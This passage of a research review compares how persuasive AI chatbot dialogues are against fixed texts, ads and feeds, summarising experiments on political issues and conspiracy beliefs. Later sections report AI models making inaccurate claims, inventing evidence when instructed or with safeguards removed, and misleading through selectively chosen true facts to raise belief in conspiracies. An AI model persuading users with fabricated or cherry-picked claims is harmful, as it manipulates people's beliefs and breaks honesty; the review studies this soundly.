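An advertisement one SD better than average is therefore about 50% more effective. In the presidential race, choosing it would have raised the effect from about 0.8 to 1.2 points. Even an advertisement two SDs better would have moved people by only 1.5 points. In 2018, the same choice would have moved them by about 5 points, perhaps because many voters knew little about the candidates.

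An improvement of half is valuable to a campaign. Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns that could either broadcast an untested advertisement or spend part of their budget on tests to find a better one. They assumed that broadcasting gains one vote for every $200. A campaign with $5 million would win 25,000 votes without tests and about 15,200 more with them, an increase of around 60%. With $1 million, the increase would be closer to 30%, because a smaller campaign can afford less testing. These figures depend on the untested assumption that advertisements that do better in surveys also do better on television by the same proportion. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells the tests.

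A recommender could use these differences only if there were a way to tell which items persuade. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants record whether each advertisement was positive or negative, what emotions it appealed to, who spoke in it, whether it cited facts and how expensive it looked. Across 39 sets of comparisons from the different elections, the only consistent pattern was that pushier advertisements did more to improve people's opinion of a candidate. They did not reliably have a larger effect on the vote.

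The people in these tests had little choice about what to watch. Swayable showed them one video, measured their opinion immediately afterwards, and compared them with people who had seen nothing political. These conditions all favour a large effect, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller ones outside surveys. Yet the averages are only one or two points. Even with a captive audience, a short video made to persuade is evidently less persuasive than a conversation with a chatbot.

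### Matching messages to people

The advertisement that persuades best overall may not be the best one for many viewers. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether a campaign does better by showing different people different messages. They first measured how existing policy advertisements affected different kinds of people. They then used machine learning to predict which advertisement would persuade each new person most, and compared this method with simpler ones, such as showing everyone the advertisement that had done best overall.

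When all the messages argued for the same policy, matching outperformed the alternatives by an average of 70% or more. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies that Tappin and colleagues studied. It was also smaller in a second study, which used the method to choose which policy to discuss with each person. As with Hewitt's figures, the gain is a percentage of a small effect. If the best general message moves people by 2 points, a 70% improvement raises that to 3.4 points.

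According to MIT Sloan, matching on one attribute of a person worked as well as matching on several, such as ideology, age and moral values together. MIT News quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, as saying "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," by which he meant targeting on many attributes at once. A feed with years of data about each user might therefore have little advantage in persuasion over a campaign that knows only which party someone supports.

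All these attributes are traits, so the study does not test tailoring to people's beliefs. A large stock of existing messages might be more useful for answering objections that people have stated.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes four further studies, in which political advertisements worked slightly better when they fitted the reader's personality. In a simulation based on the results, better matching persuaded about 2,500 more people per 100,000. But "persuaded" here means that people rated the advertisement as persuasive, which they can do without changing their minds.

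Tappin's team, like Hewitt's, showed people the messages in a survey. Their 70% advantage was measured among people who had already seen the message, so we can't tell from it whether a matched message would also hold attention better in a feed. If it did, the advantage in ordinary use could be larger than 70%, but if people skipped both messages, there would be almost nothing to gain.

### How much the goal adds

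To isolate the effect of choosing material in order to persuade, an experiment has to compare two selections of existing material that get the same attention. On X, such a comparison showed a change of 2 to 2.5 degrees in a week, whereas the Facebook experiments had found almost none. A well-chosen advertisement has about 50% more effect than the average one, and matching it to its audience can add a further 70% in favourable cases. If the two gains multiplied, which nobody has tested, they would raise an average effect of 1.2 points to about 3.

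Search results are the exception, with shifts of around 10 points among people who had no firm view and wanted, or had at least agreed, to look something up. Similarly, the vaccine leaflet in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues matched a chatbot's effect when parents had to keep it on screen for three minutes. Existing texts can evidently have large effects on undecided people who read them. Ranking content to persuade helps by putting such a text first, but it does not ensure that an undecided person will read it.

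No experiment described here ranked a working feed by how much each post was likely to change its reader's opinion. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of the explanation from goals, but it would be hard to run. Platforms record clicks and viewing time but rarely learn what people believe afterwards. Hewitt's results suggest that platforms could not predict a post's persuasiveness from its obvious features, so they would have to survey people. At the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt's team assumed, testing one item on 500 people costs $1,250. A campaign can afford that for ten advertisements. A feed that chooses from more than a thousand posts per user every day could test only a tiny fraction of them, although a platform that wanted to promote a few messages to millions of people could test those cheaply.

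The difference in goals therefore explains part of the gap in persuasiveness between feeds and chatbots. Feeds that rank for engagement could be more persuasive if they ranked existing posts for a different purpose. In an ordinary feed, the best available estimate of the gain is a couple of points on a measure of feelings towards the other party, which is too small to explain most of the gap.

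## Does a live AI dialogue persuade more than a fixed text?

Researchers can test what the chance to reply adds by using one AI model with the same persuasive goal in two formats. Some people read a finished message from the model, and others argue with it. If the second group changes its mind more, the cause must be something the dialogue adds, such as answers to objections or more words.

The largest test of this kind is part of the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The experiments covered 707 political issues, including housing, tax and immigration. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with one of 19 AI models, instructed to move them towards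 a particular position, and rated the same statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The models ranged from small ones that anyone can download to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time. The researchers also varied the models' strategies, telling some to rely on facts, for example, and others to tell stories.

A conversation could last up to ten turns. Participants could stop after two and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

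In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation with the AI. The same model wrote the messages and held the conversations within each experiment, GPT-4o in one and GPT-4.5 in the other. The conversations moved people 2.94 points further than the messages with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5 (52% more). Chance alone would very rarely produce differences this large (P < 0.001 for both).

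### How much the fixed text achieved

These figures also show how well the message did. Let *T* be the effect of the text and *D* the effect of the dialogue, both measured against the control group. For GPT-4o, *D* is 2.94 points more than *T* and also 1.41 times *T*, so

$$T = \frac{2.94}{0.41} \approx 7.2, \qquad D \approx 7.2 + 2.9 = 10.1, \qquad \frac{T}{D} = \frac{1}{1.41} \approx 0.71$$

The same calculation for GPT-4.5 gives 6.9 points for the text and 10.5 for the dialogue, a ratio of 0.66. The dialogue figure matches the 10.51 points that Hackenburg and colleagues separately report for conversations with GPT-4.5. A fixed text achieved about seven points, roughly two-thirds or more of the dialogue's effect.

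Most adults can read the 200-word text in about a minute, while the average conversation took nine minutes. The text had an effect of about seven points, and the conversation's effect was about three points larger.

A three-point gain is still worthwhile, but the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of format. In conversation, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, moved people by only about 6 points in conversation, slightly less than GPT-4o's 200-word message did. These two results come from different experiments, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a good text can match a live conversation with a weak model.

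The recruitment process may have favoured the dialogue. Participants first had to pass a short writing test, which excluded some of the people least able or willing to type out their views. These people would presumably get less from a conversation, but could read a message as easily as anyone else.

### What remained after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first experiment a month later. The conversations with GPT-4o still had 36% to 42% of their immediate effect, depending on the set of issues.

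These percentages are for the dialogue only, so they can't show whether its advantage over the text lasted. If the text's effect faded at the same rate, the dialogue's 2.9-point advantage with GPT-4o would have shrunk to a little over one point. But the text's effect might have faded faster. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) set out to test the elaboration likelihood model, a long-standing theory in psychology. According to this theory, people who think hard about an argument change their minds more, and for longer, than people who take it in passively. A dialogue makes people think about what to say next, so the theory predicts that its effect will last longer.

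Other evidence also suggests that the effects of dialogue can last. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports an experiment in which 811 Americans could talk with GPT-4o for six minutes about American support for Ukraine. For one group, the chatbot argued for keeping support at its current level, the middle option on a seven-point scale. For the other, it tried to confirm whatever people already thought. About 33% of the first group moved closer to the middle, compared with 9% of the second. A month later, Walter sent participants another survey, using a different account and design so that they wouldn't connect it with the experiment. About 70% responded, and the effect was still statistically significant, so people probably hadn't merely told the researcher what he wanted to hear. But no group read a text, so the experiment can't show which format's effects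 last longer.

### Short conversations about immigration and schools

Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for dialogue. In May 2024, they ran two studies of Americans, one on immigration with 1,862 participants and one on the place of political and social views in school classrooms with 1,819. Each study had six groups of about 310 people. GPT-4 wrote persuasive messages for four of the groups, always arguing against the participant's position if they had one.

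- One group read a single generic message. GPT-4 wrote a new version for each person but knew nothing about them beyond the side it had to argue.
- A second group read a single message that GPT-4 had written using the person's demographic and political details.
- A third had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly.
- A fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from therapy. GPT-4 offered no arguments of its own and asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves.

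The other two groups read or chatted about board games and served as controls.

The two kinds of message and the direct conversation had similar effects, mostly between 2.5 and 4 points. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on views about immigration. The researchers had expected the effects to rise in the order listed above.

These studies kept the arguments more alike than Hackenburg's did. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize the main argument of each message or conversation in one sentence, and the summaries overlapped heavily between groups. The researchers say that participants spent only a few seconds to a few minutes on the AI's material, and that longer conversations might have worked differently.

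The result may conflict with Hackenburg's less than it seems to. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between groups, which makes a three-point advantage unlikely. But the dialogue's advantage may be proportional to the text's effect rather than a fixed number of points. If so, when a text moves people by 3 points, a dialogue that is 41% to 52% more persuasive would move them by another 1.2 to 1.6, and the studies could easily have missed that. The sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so if 310 people per group are enough to detect 1.5 to 2 points, detecting 1.2 would take roughly 500 to 900.

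However, the single messages were as persuasive as the conversations on both topics, and sometimes more so. The data don't rule out a small benefit from conversation, but they provide no evidence of one.

### The same ten arguments as a chat or a list

Walter's second experiment, in August 2025, controlled the arguments more tightly. Walter asked Americans whether the country should reduce the number of immigrants it admits each year, on a seven-point scale from complete agreement to complete disagreement, and excluded those who chose the middle option. Walter then tried three ways of moving the others towards the middle, using a list of ten arguments, five for each side.

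One group of 277 people read the list of about 550 words. Another 287 people talked with GPT-4o, which had the same list in its instructions. The remaining 283 chatted with a participant from the opposite side, who also had the list and would earn a $1 bonus for moving them closer to the middle.

| Format | Average movement towards the middle, in scale steps (95% confidence interval) | The same movement on a 100-point scale |
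|---|---|---|
| Static text | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.36) | 4.1 points |
| AI dialogue | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.26) | 2.4 points |
| Paid human persuader | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.22) | 1.6 points |

The text was the most persuasive format, but its lead over the AI might be due to chance. People's final positions did not differ significantly between the two (P = 0.204, corrected for multiple comparisons). Another analysis, which adjusted for starting positions, other characteristics and how much people said they had learned, favoured the text (P = 0.041). But the format itself could affect learning, so adjusting for learning may have distorted that result.

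A rough calculation from the uncertainty in the two estimates puts the true difference between a 4.5-point lead for the text and a lead of about 1 point for the dialogue. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that dialogue is much more persuasive, at least when both formats draw on the same arguments.

The study had no untreated group, so the changes in the table can't be read as persuasive effects. They may include some drift towards the middle that would have happened anyway. That drift should be similar in all three groups, so the comparison between formats is still fair. The goal was also unusual, because Walter's chatbot had to move people to the middle, whereas a campaign wants to win them over to its side. Moving someone past the middle counted as less of a success.

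### Open-ended chat in Hebrew

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, tried to make the conversation more natural. Their main experiment, in Hebrew, had 200 participants in four groups of 50. Everyone answered five yes-or-no questions about policy in Israel, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat and whether to raise child allowances. One group then chatted about the questions with a GPT-4 bot on Telegram, with no limit on the length or number of messages. A second group read one paragraph by the bot on each question. A third chatted with human partners in the same way as the first, and the fourth read paragraphs written by humans. Everyone then answered the questions again.

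People who chatted with the bot changed 19.2% of their answers (48 of 250), and people who read its paragraphs changed 18.4% (46 of 250). Each group had 50 people answering five questions each. Havin and Kleinman conclude that reading a paragraph mattered as much as talking to a partner, but the experiment was too small to establish that. Even if all 250 answers in each group were independent, the true difference could be about 7 percentage points in either direction. If the dialogue had been 40% more effective than the paragraphs, it would have changed about 26% of answers instead of 18%, and a study this size could easily have missed that difference.

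The measure is also a poor guide to persuasion because it counts every changed answer, including changes away from the bot's view. The bot took its positions at random, so some participants already agreed with it. People who chatted with the bot changed their answers mainly when they had disagreed with it. This pattern was less clear among those who read its paragraphs, some of whom changed answers that had initially matched the bot's view. Part of the 18.4% may therefore be random inconsistency, in which case the dialogue could have been more persuasive despite the similar totals.

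### Pooling the studies does not settle it

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Overall, AI and human persuaders did about equally well, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers also checked whether the result depended on the format.

But each of the 12 estimates compares an AI with a human in the same format. With *D* for dialogue and *T* for text, comparing the two sets of estimates measures

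$$(D_{\text{AI}} - D_{\text{human}}) - (T_{\text{AI}} - T_{\text{human}})$$

whereas the effect of letting an AI hold a conversation is $D_{\text{AI}} - T_{\text{AI}}$. Suppose that AI and human persuaders both move people by 10 points in conversation and by 7 points in writing. Dialogue is then 3 points better for both, yet the first expression equals zero.

It is unclear whether AI does better relative to humans in conversation than in single messages. When Hölbling and colleagues looked at format alone, AI did 0.05 SD worse relative to humans with single messages, and the difference was not significant. When they also allowed for the model and the subject, the difference grew to 0.49 SD and became significant. They warn that this second analysis may be fitting noise, since it estimates the influence of five characteristics from only 12 results. It also implies that the older GPT-3 models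 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

The underlying data make the estimate fragile. All the results for GPT-3 models come from single messages, and all those for Anthropic's Claude models come from conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, with two estimates from political debates and two from stories about health. The literature search also ended in May 2025, before Hackenburg and colleagues released their much larger study.

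### Why the studies disagree

Two vaccine trials compared a chatbot with an official leaflet or brochure, and neither found a clear advantage for the chatbot.

| Study | Fixed text | Dialogue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200 words | Nine minutes on average | Dialogue ahead by 2.9 and 3.6 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message | Six turns, a few minutes at most | No clear difference |
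| Walter | Ten arguments, about 550 words | Chat based on the same ten arguments | Text ahead, possibly by chance |
| Havin and Kleinman | One paragraph on each of five questions | Unlimited chat on Telegram | No clear difference, but a very small study |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Leaflet of several hundred words, on screen for at least three minutes | Chatbot that wrote about 820 words | No clear difference |

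The amount of material seems the most promising explanation. The dialogue was clearly more persuasive where the text was only 200 words long and the conversation lasted nine minutes. In that time, a model can make many more points than fit into 200 words, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more checkable claims tended to persuade more. In Walter's experiment, readers of the text saw all ten arguments, while a typical conversation with the AI used only four of them, plus one other. The vaccine leaflet was also longer than 200 words. Argyle's studies compared a short message with a short conversation that made much the same case.

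If this explanation is right, much of the dialogue's advantage in Hackenburg's study came from saying more, and a longer text could have closed some of the gap. None of these studies tested this by varying only the length of the text. A good test would show some people the transcript of someone else's conversation. They would read as many words and claims as the original participant, but the replies would answer another person's objections.

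The topic probably also matters. Most Americans have heard plenty of arguments about immigration, while many of Hackenburg's 707 issues would have been less familiar. Hackenburg's participants who initially disagreed with the AI moved by an average of 15.2 points in conversation. Argyle's participants, most of whom also started on the opposite side, moved by no more than about 4 points in any format. A difference between formats is hard to detect when all the effects are small. But small effects can't be the whole explanation, because both formats had large effects in the vaccine trials and the dialogue still wasn't clearly more persuasive.

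The choice of model explains less of the difference in results. GPT-4 was a year old when Argyle and colleagues used it, and a newer model might have made better use of the conversation. But Walter's and Sehgal's studies both used GPT-4o, and dialogue had an advantage with that model in Hackenburg's study. All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

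The smaller studies could have missed a modest advantage for dialogue because they had low statistical power, but that doesn't explain why the text persuaded more in Walter's study. Overall, there is good evidence that a long conversation persuades better than a 200-word message, but no good evidence yet that it persuades better than a longer text that makes the same points.

### What else a conversation changes

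Dialogue had clearer advantages in how people felt about the experience. Walter's participants enjoyed the AI conversation more than the text and felt that it better addressed their individual concerns. People moved further towards the middle if they said they had learned something, had come to see familiar facts differently or trusted the source. But once Walter controlled for those answers, people who had enjoyed the conversation more or felt better heard did not move significantly further. These results are only correlations, since Walter could not assign people to enjoy the chat or trust the AI.

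Walter also found that people whose AI conversations contained more arguments were persuaded less, and suggests that the extra arguments added little new information. But people's resistance could instead have caused the extra arguments. In the first experiment, the chatbot had instructions to end the conversation only once the person was convinced, and Walter says the second experiment's chatbot worked the same way. Such a chatbot will produce more arguments for people who keep resisting.

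Conversation may also soften feelings towards opponents, although the evidence is thin. People's agreement that their opponents shared their moral values rose by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale after they talked with Walter's AI and by 0.6 points after they read the text, but the difference between the two was not significant. In Argyle's study of schools, both kinds of conversation made people more willing to see opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect, while neither kind of message did. The conversations did not have this effect in the immigration study. Argyle and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the AI often appealed to tolerance when it argued about schools, so the change may have come from the argument rather than the format.

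Outside an experiment, enjoyment could also help a persuader by keeping people in the conversation longer, whereas readers can stop partway through a dull text. These studies could not measure much of that benefit, because they paid people to take part and most made sure that readers saw the text.

### A purpose-written text is not a typical post

A fixed text achieved seven points in Hackenburg's study, but this does not show that a feed could do the same by choosing existing content well. An advanced model wrote each message to argue for the position that the researchers were about to ask the reader about. The reader had also agreed to take a survey and had little else to look at.

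A post in a feed rarely meets any of these conditions. Most Facebook posts are not about politics, and a political post may be unrelated to the question in a later survey. Its author may want to amuse friends or annoy opponents rather than persuade anyone. Even the campaign advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues studied had much smaller effects than these texts.

In Hackenburg's comparison, a conversation with GPT-4o had an effect of about ten points, and taking away the chance to reply reduced this by about three. The remaining seven points are the effect of a good text on the right subject compared with no text. Most of the gap between a chatbot and an ordinary feed must therefore come from differences other than the chance to reply, such as what the text says, whether anyone reads it and what the researchers compare it with.

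An AI could write texts like these in advance, and a recommender could in principle choose among them as it does among any other items. One 200-word message for each of the 707 issues would total about 141,000 words, roughly the length of a long novel. For broad political questions, a lack of suitable texts therefore looks easy to fix. Preparing a text for every private worry, such as the mother's fear that the HPV vaccine is too new, would be harder.

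## Which part of the dialogue does the persuading?

A chatbot might change people's minds because it knows who they are, answers their objections, or supplies a lot of facts, or because people behave differently towards a machine than towards a human opponent. A recommender that can only rank existing articles can provide plenty of facts, but it can't answer a reader's objections. It is therefore at a serious disadvantage if chatbots persuade mainly by answering objections, and a much smaller one if they persuade mainly by supplying facts.

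### Knowing the person in advance

In their 2025 study of British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the AI models the participant's opinion and reasons in advance, and in some cases personal details. This personalization made a conversation 0.43 points more persuasive on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalization added more than one point in any experiment. A typical conversation moved people 9.4 points, so personalization increased the effect by about 5% on average.

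Tailoring to personal traits seems to add little. The methods that used personal details did about as well as the one that used only opinions and reasons, although the methods also differed in other ways. Similarly, in the research on existing advertisements, matching on one attribute worked as well as matching on several.

The result says much less about belief tailoring, because every conversation in the comparison was live. Suppose a chatbot is talking to the mother who worries that the HPV vaccine is too new. If it has read her explanation, it can start with long-term safety. If it hasn't, it starts with the general case for vaccination, she replies that the vaccine is too new, and its second message deals with that. By the end, both versions have answered her. The experiment measured

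$$D_{\text{informed}} - D_{\text{uninformed}}$$

where each *D* is the effect of a live dialogue. Whatever the answers to objections contribute is part of both terms and largely cancels out, just as the shared influence of two feeds cancels out in a feed experiment. The 0.43 points are the value of a head start of a turn or two.

To measure how much responding to the person adds to persuasion, researchers would need to compare an ordinary chatbot with one that doesn't respond, for example one that sends the same arguments in the same order whatever the person types. Hackenburg and colleagues did not include such a condition. They did test deep canvassing, a door-to-door campaigning technique in which the canvasser draws out a person's views before offering any arguments, as one of eight strategies they gave the models. Models told to use it were less persuasive than models told only to be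 as persuasive as possible, perhaps because asking questions left fewer turns for making a case.

### Counting the facts

The most effective of the eight strategies was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

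The researchers assigned the strategies at random, so the strategies caused the differences in persuasion. But they did not directly assign the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also change a message's tone or structure. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to nearly perfect.

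The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points and made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with 9.4 points and 5.6 claims for the average combination. At 0.30 points per claim, the 16.5 extra claims would account for 5.0 points of the 6.5-point difference. Claims explain less of the reward model's effect. When it chose the replies of two open-source models, persuasion rose by 2.3 points, but the number of claims rose by only 1.15, which would add about 0.35 points at the same rate. The reward model must have been selecting for something besides the number of claims. Across the study's conditions, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion.

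The extra claims were less reliable. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to provide facts and 78% under the other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of persuasion than a cause of it. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test, though, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones.

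### Taking the facts away

Experiments on conspiracy theories give stronger evidence, because the researchers removed the facts and measured the effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%. Corrections usually have modest effects, and many psychologists had concluded that conspiracy beliefs meet emotional needs and resist evidence. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had failed because their evidence was not compelling or specific enough.

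The same three researchers changed the treatment one feature at a time in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI summarized this in a one-sentence statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then argued against the statement, and participants rated it again. The first study had 1,290 participants, whose initial ratings averaged about 82.

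| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Original: GPT-4 argues with facts and reasons | 10.9 points (8.7 to 13.1) |
| GPT-4 has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points (7.9 to 15.3) |
| GPT-4 keeps its replies as short as it can | 13.8 points (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 points (8.0 to 15.7) |
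| Researchers warn that the AI will try to change the person's mind | 9.1 points (5.7 to 12.5) |
| GPT-4 has to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points (1.4 to 6.3) |

Two further versions changed only how the researchers measured belief, and they made no detectable difference either. Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In that version, GPT-4 still told participants that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and feelings. In 91% of cases, its first message asked them to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

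The instruction also ruled out counterarguments and reasoning, so the experiment shows the combined effect of evidence and argument. The other features may also contribute, but the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. If a friendly tone added two points, the researchers would probably have missed it.

Facts also mattered in conversations about elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models talk to voters. *Just the Facts* reports that in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, the models became far less persuasive when the researchers barred them from making factual claims. The importance of evidence is therefore not limited to conspiracy theories, where the facts are unusually one-sided.

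### The right facts or more facts

The version with short replies complicates the link between persuasion and the number of claims. GPT-4 wrote an average of 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and made about 18 claims instead of 26. At the rate from the British study, losing eight or nine claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points, but the estimated effect was 2.7 points larger, with a plausible range from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. The two studies extracted claims in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that extra facts eventually stop helping. Costello and colleagues suggest that finding the right counterevidence may matter more than presenting a lot of it.

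If so, belief tailoring and information work together. One claim in the study was that the flag on the moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. That fact is relevant to someone who thinks the landings were faked because the flag seems to wave. A dozen facts about rocket fuel would raise the information density without addressing that person's reason for believing the landings were faked.

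A second study, with 903 participants, tested whether tailoring needs a dialogue. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, either held a conversation or wrote a single message in response to what the person had said about the theory and their reasons for believing it. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message, and 1.4 in a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic. The researchers estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a range from 58% to 101%.

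Most of the effect therefore remained when people could not reply. It's still unclear how much of it came from the tailoring, since nobody in the study read a message written for someone else. Two people who believe the moon landings were faked may well have the same reasons, in which case a message written for one would also work on the other.

### Facts that are not true

Factual claims can persuade even when they are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief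 by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two directions was not statistically significant for either version.

These are changes from people's own starting points, because the experiments had no control group. The researchers justify this with earlier studies, in which belief barely changed after a conversation about an unrelated topic.

In the third experiment, GPT-4o had instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but arguing for them now raised it by only 4.6. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. In about 15% of cases it did not argue for the theory as instructed, often because it started to present the facts, which counted against the theory. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive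 as the ordinary model, because a model that may not invent evidence has little to use in support of a false conclusion.

True claims could still mislead. With the instruction in place, belief in the theories rose even though only 5.9% of the claims in favour of them were clearly false. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them, so someone who checked the claims one by one would find little to correct.

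The fourth experiment used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

People seem unable to tell good information from bad during the conversation. In the first two experiments, participants thought the AI arguing for the theory gave them more new information and better arguments than the AI arguing against it. But truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. A second conversation that corrected the false claims also reduced belief to below its starting level.

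### Debaters against a slower AI

If an AI persuades by supplying a lot of information, it should lose its lead over skilled people when it has to write as slowly and as briefly as they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in contests over British policy issues. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned more if they persuaded more.

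AI models instructed to use facts were more persuasive than the debaters. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half over each one, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly.

The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but were not significantly more persuasive than before. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

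In the same round, some participants talked to an AI that had to match the debaters' speed and message length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval of about 1.7 points either way. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. On a 100-point scale, participants gave ratings about 12 points lower for how much they had learned and for how strong the arguments were. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7 points.

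The limits cut length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A shorter message also has less room for anything, including empathy. But the same pattern appeared across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, where groups that made more claims were more persuasive. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no clear difference.

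The slower AI kept about 70% of the unrestricted AI's persuasive effect (nearly 10 points out of 14) with less than a fifth of the words and a third of the claims. Multiplying the average length of its replies by the number of turns gives roughly 350 words per conversation, compared with about 1,900 for the unrestricted AI. The first dozen claims apparently contributed far more to the effect than the next two dozen. This fits the conspiracy experiment, where halving the length of the replies did not detectably reduce persuasion.

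As in the earlier studies, accuracy hardly mattered to the participants. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI's lead had narrowed to about 1.5 points.

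### Persuading people to act

Information may matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 people and measured actions such as signing real petitions and giving money to charity. Conversations with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. Providing information helped change attitudes, as in earlier work, but the researchers found no evidence that it drove the actions.

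The contest with experts also ended by measuring donations. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

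The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which suggests that some kinds of information can move people to act. But the experiment did not compare this strategy with any other. Participants also rated the AI above the fundraisers on everything the researchers asked about, with the largest gap in how much the persuader helped them make a plan to give. The donation result is therefore good evidence that the AI was the better fundraiser, but it only weakly supports any explanation of why.

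### Arguing back less

The remaining explanation concerns the person rather than the AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to another participant. But a language model wrote every reply and always argued against the person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

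In pilot studies, people said that an AI was harder to persuade than a human. Many thought it could not hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind, so they defend their own view less.

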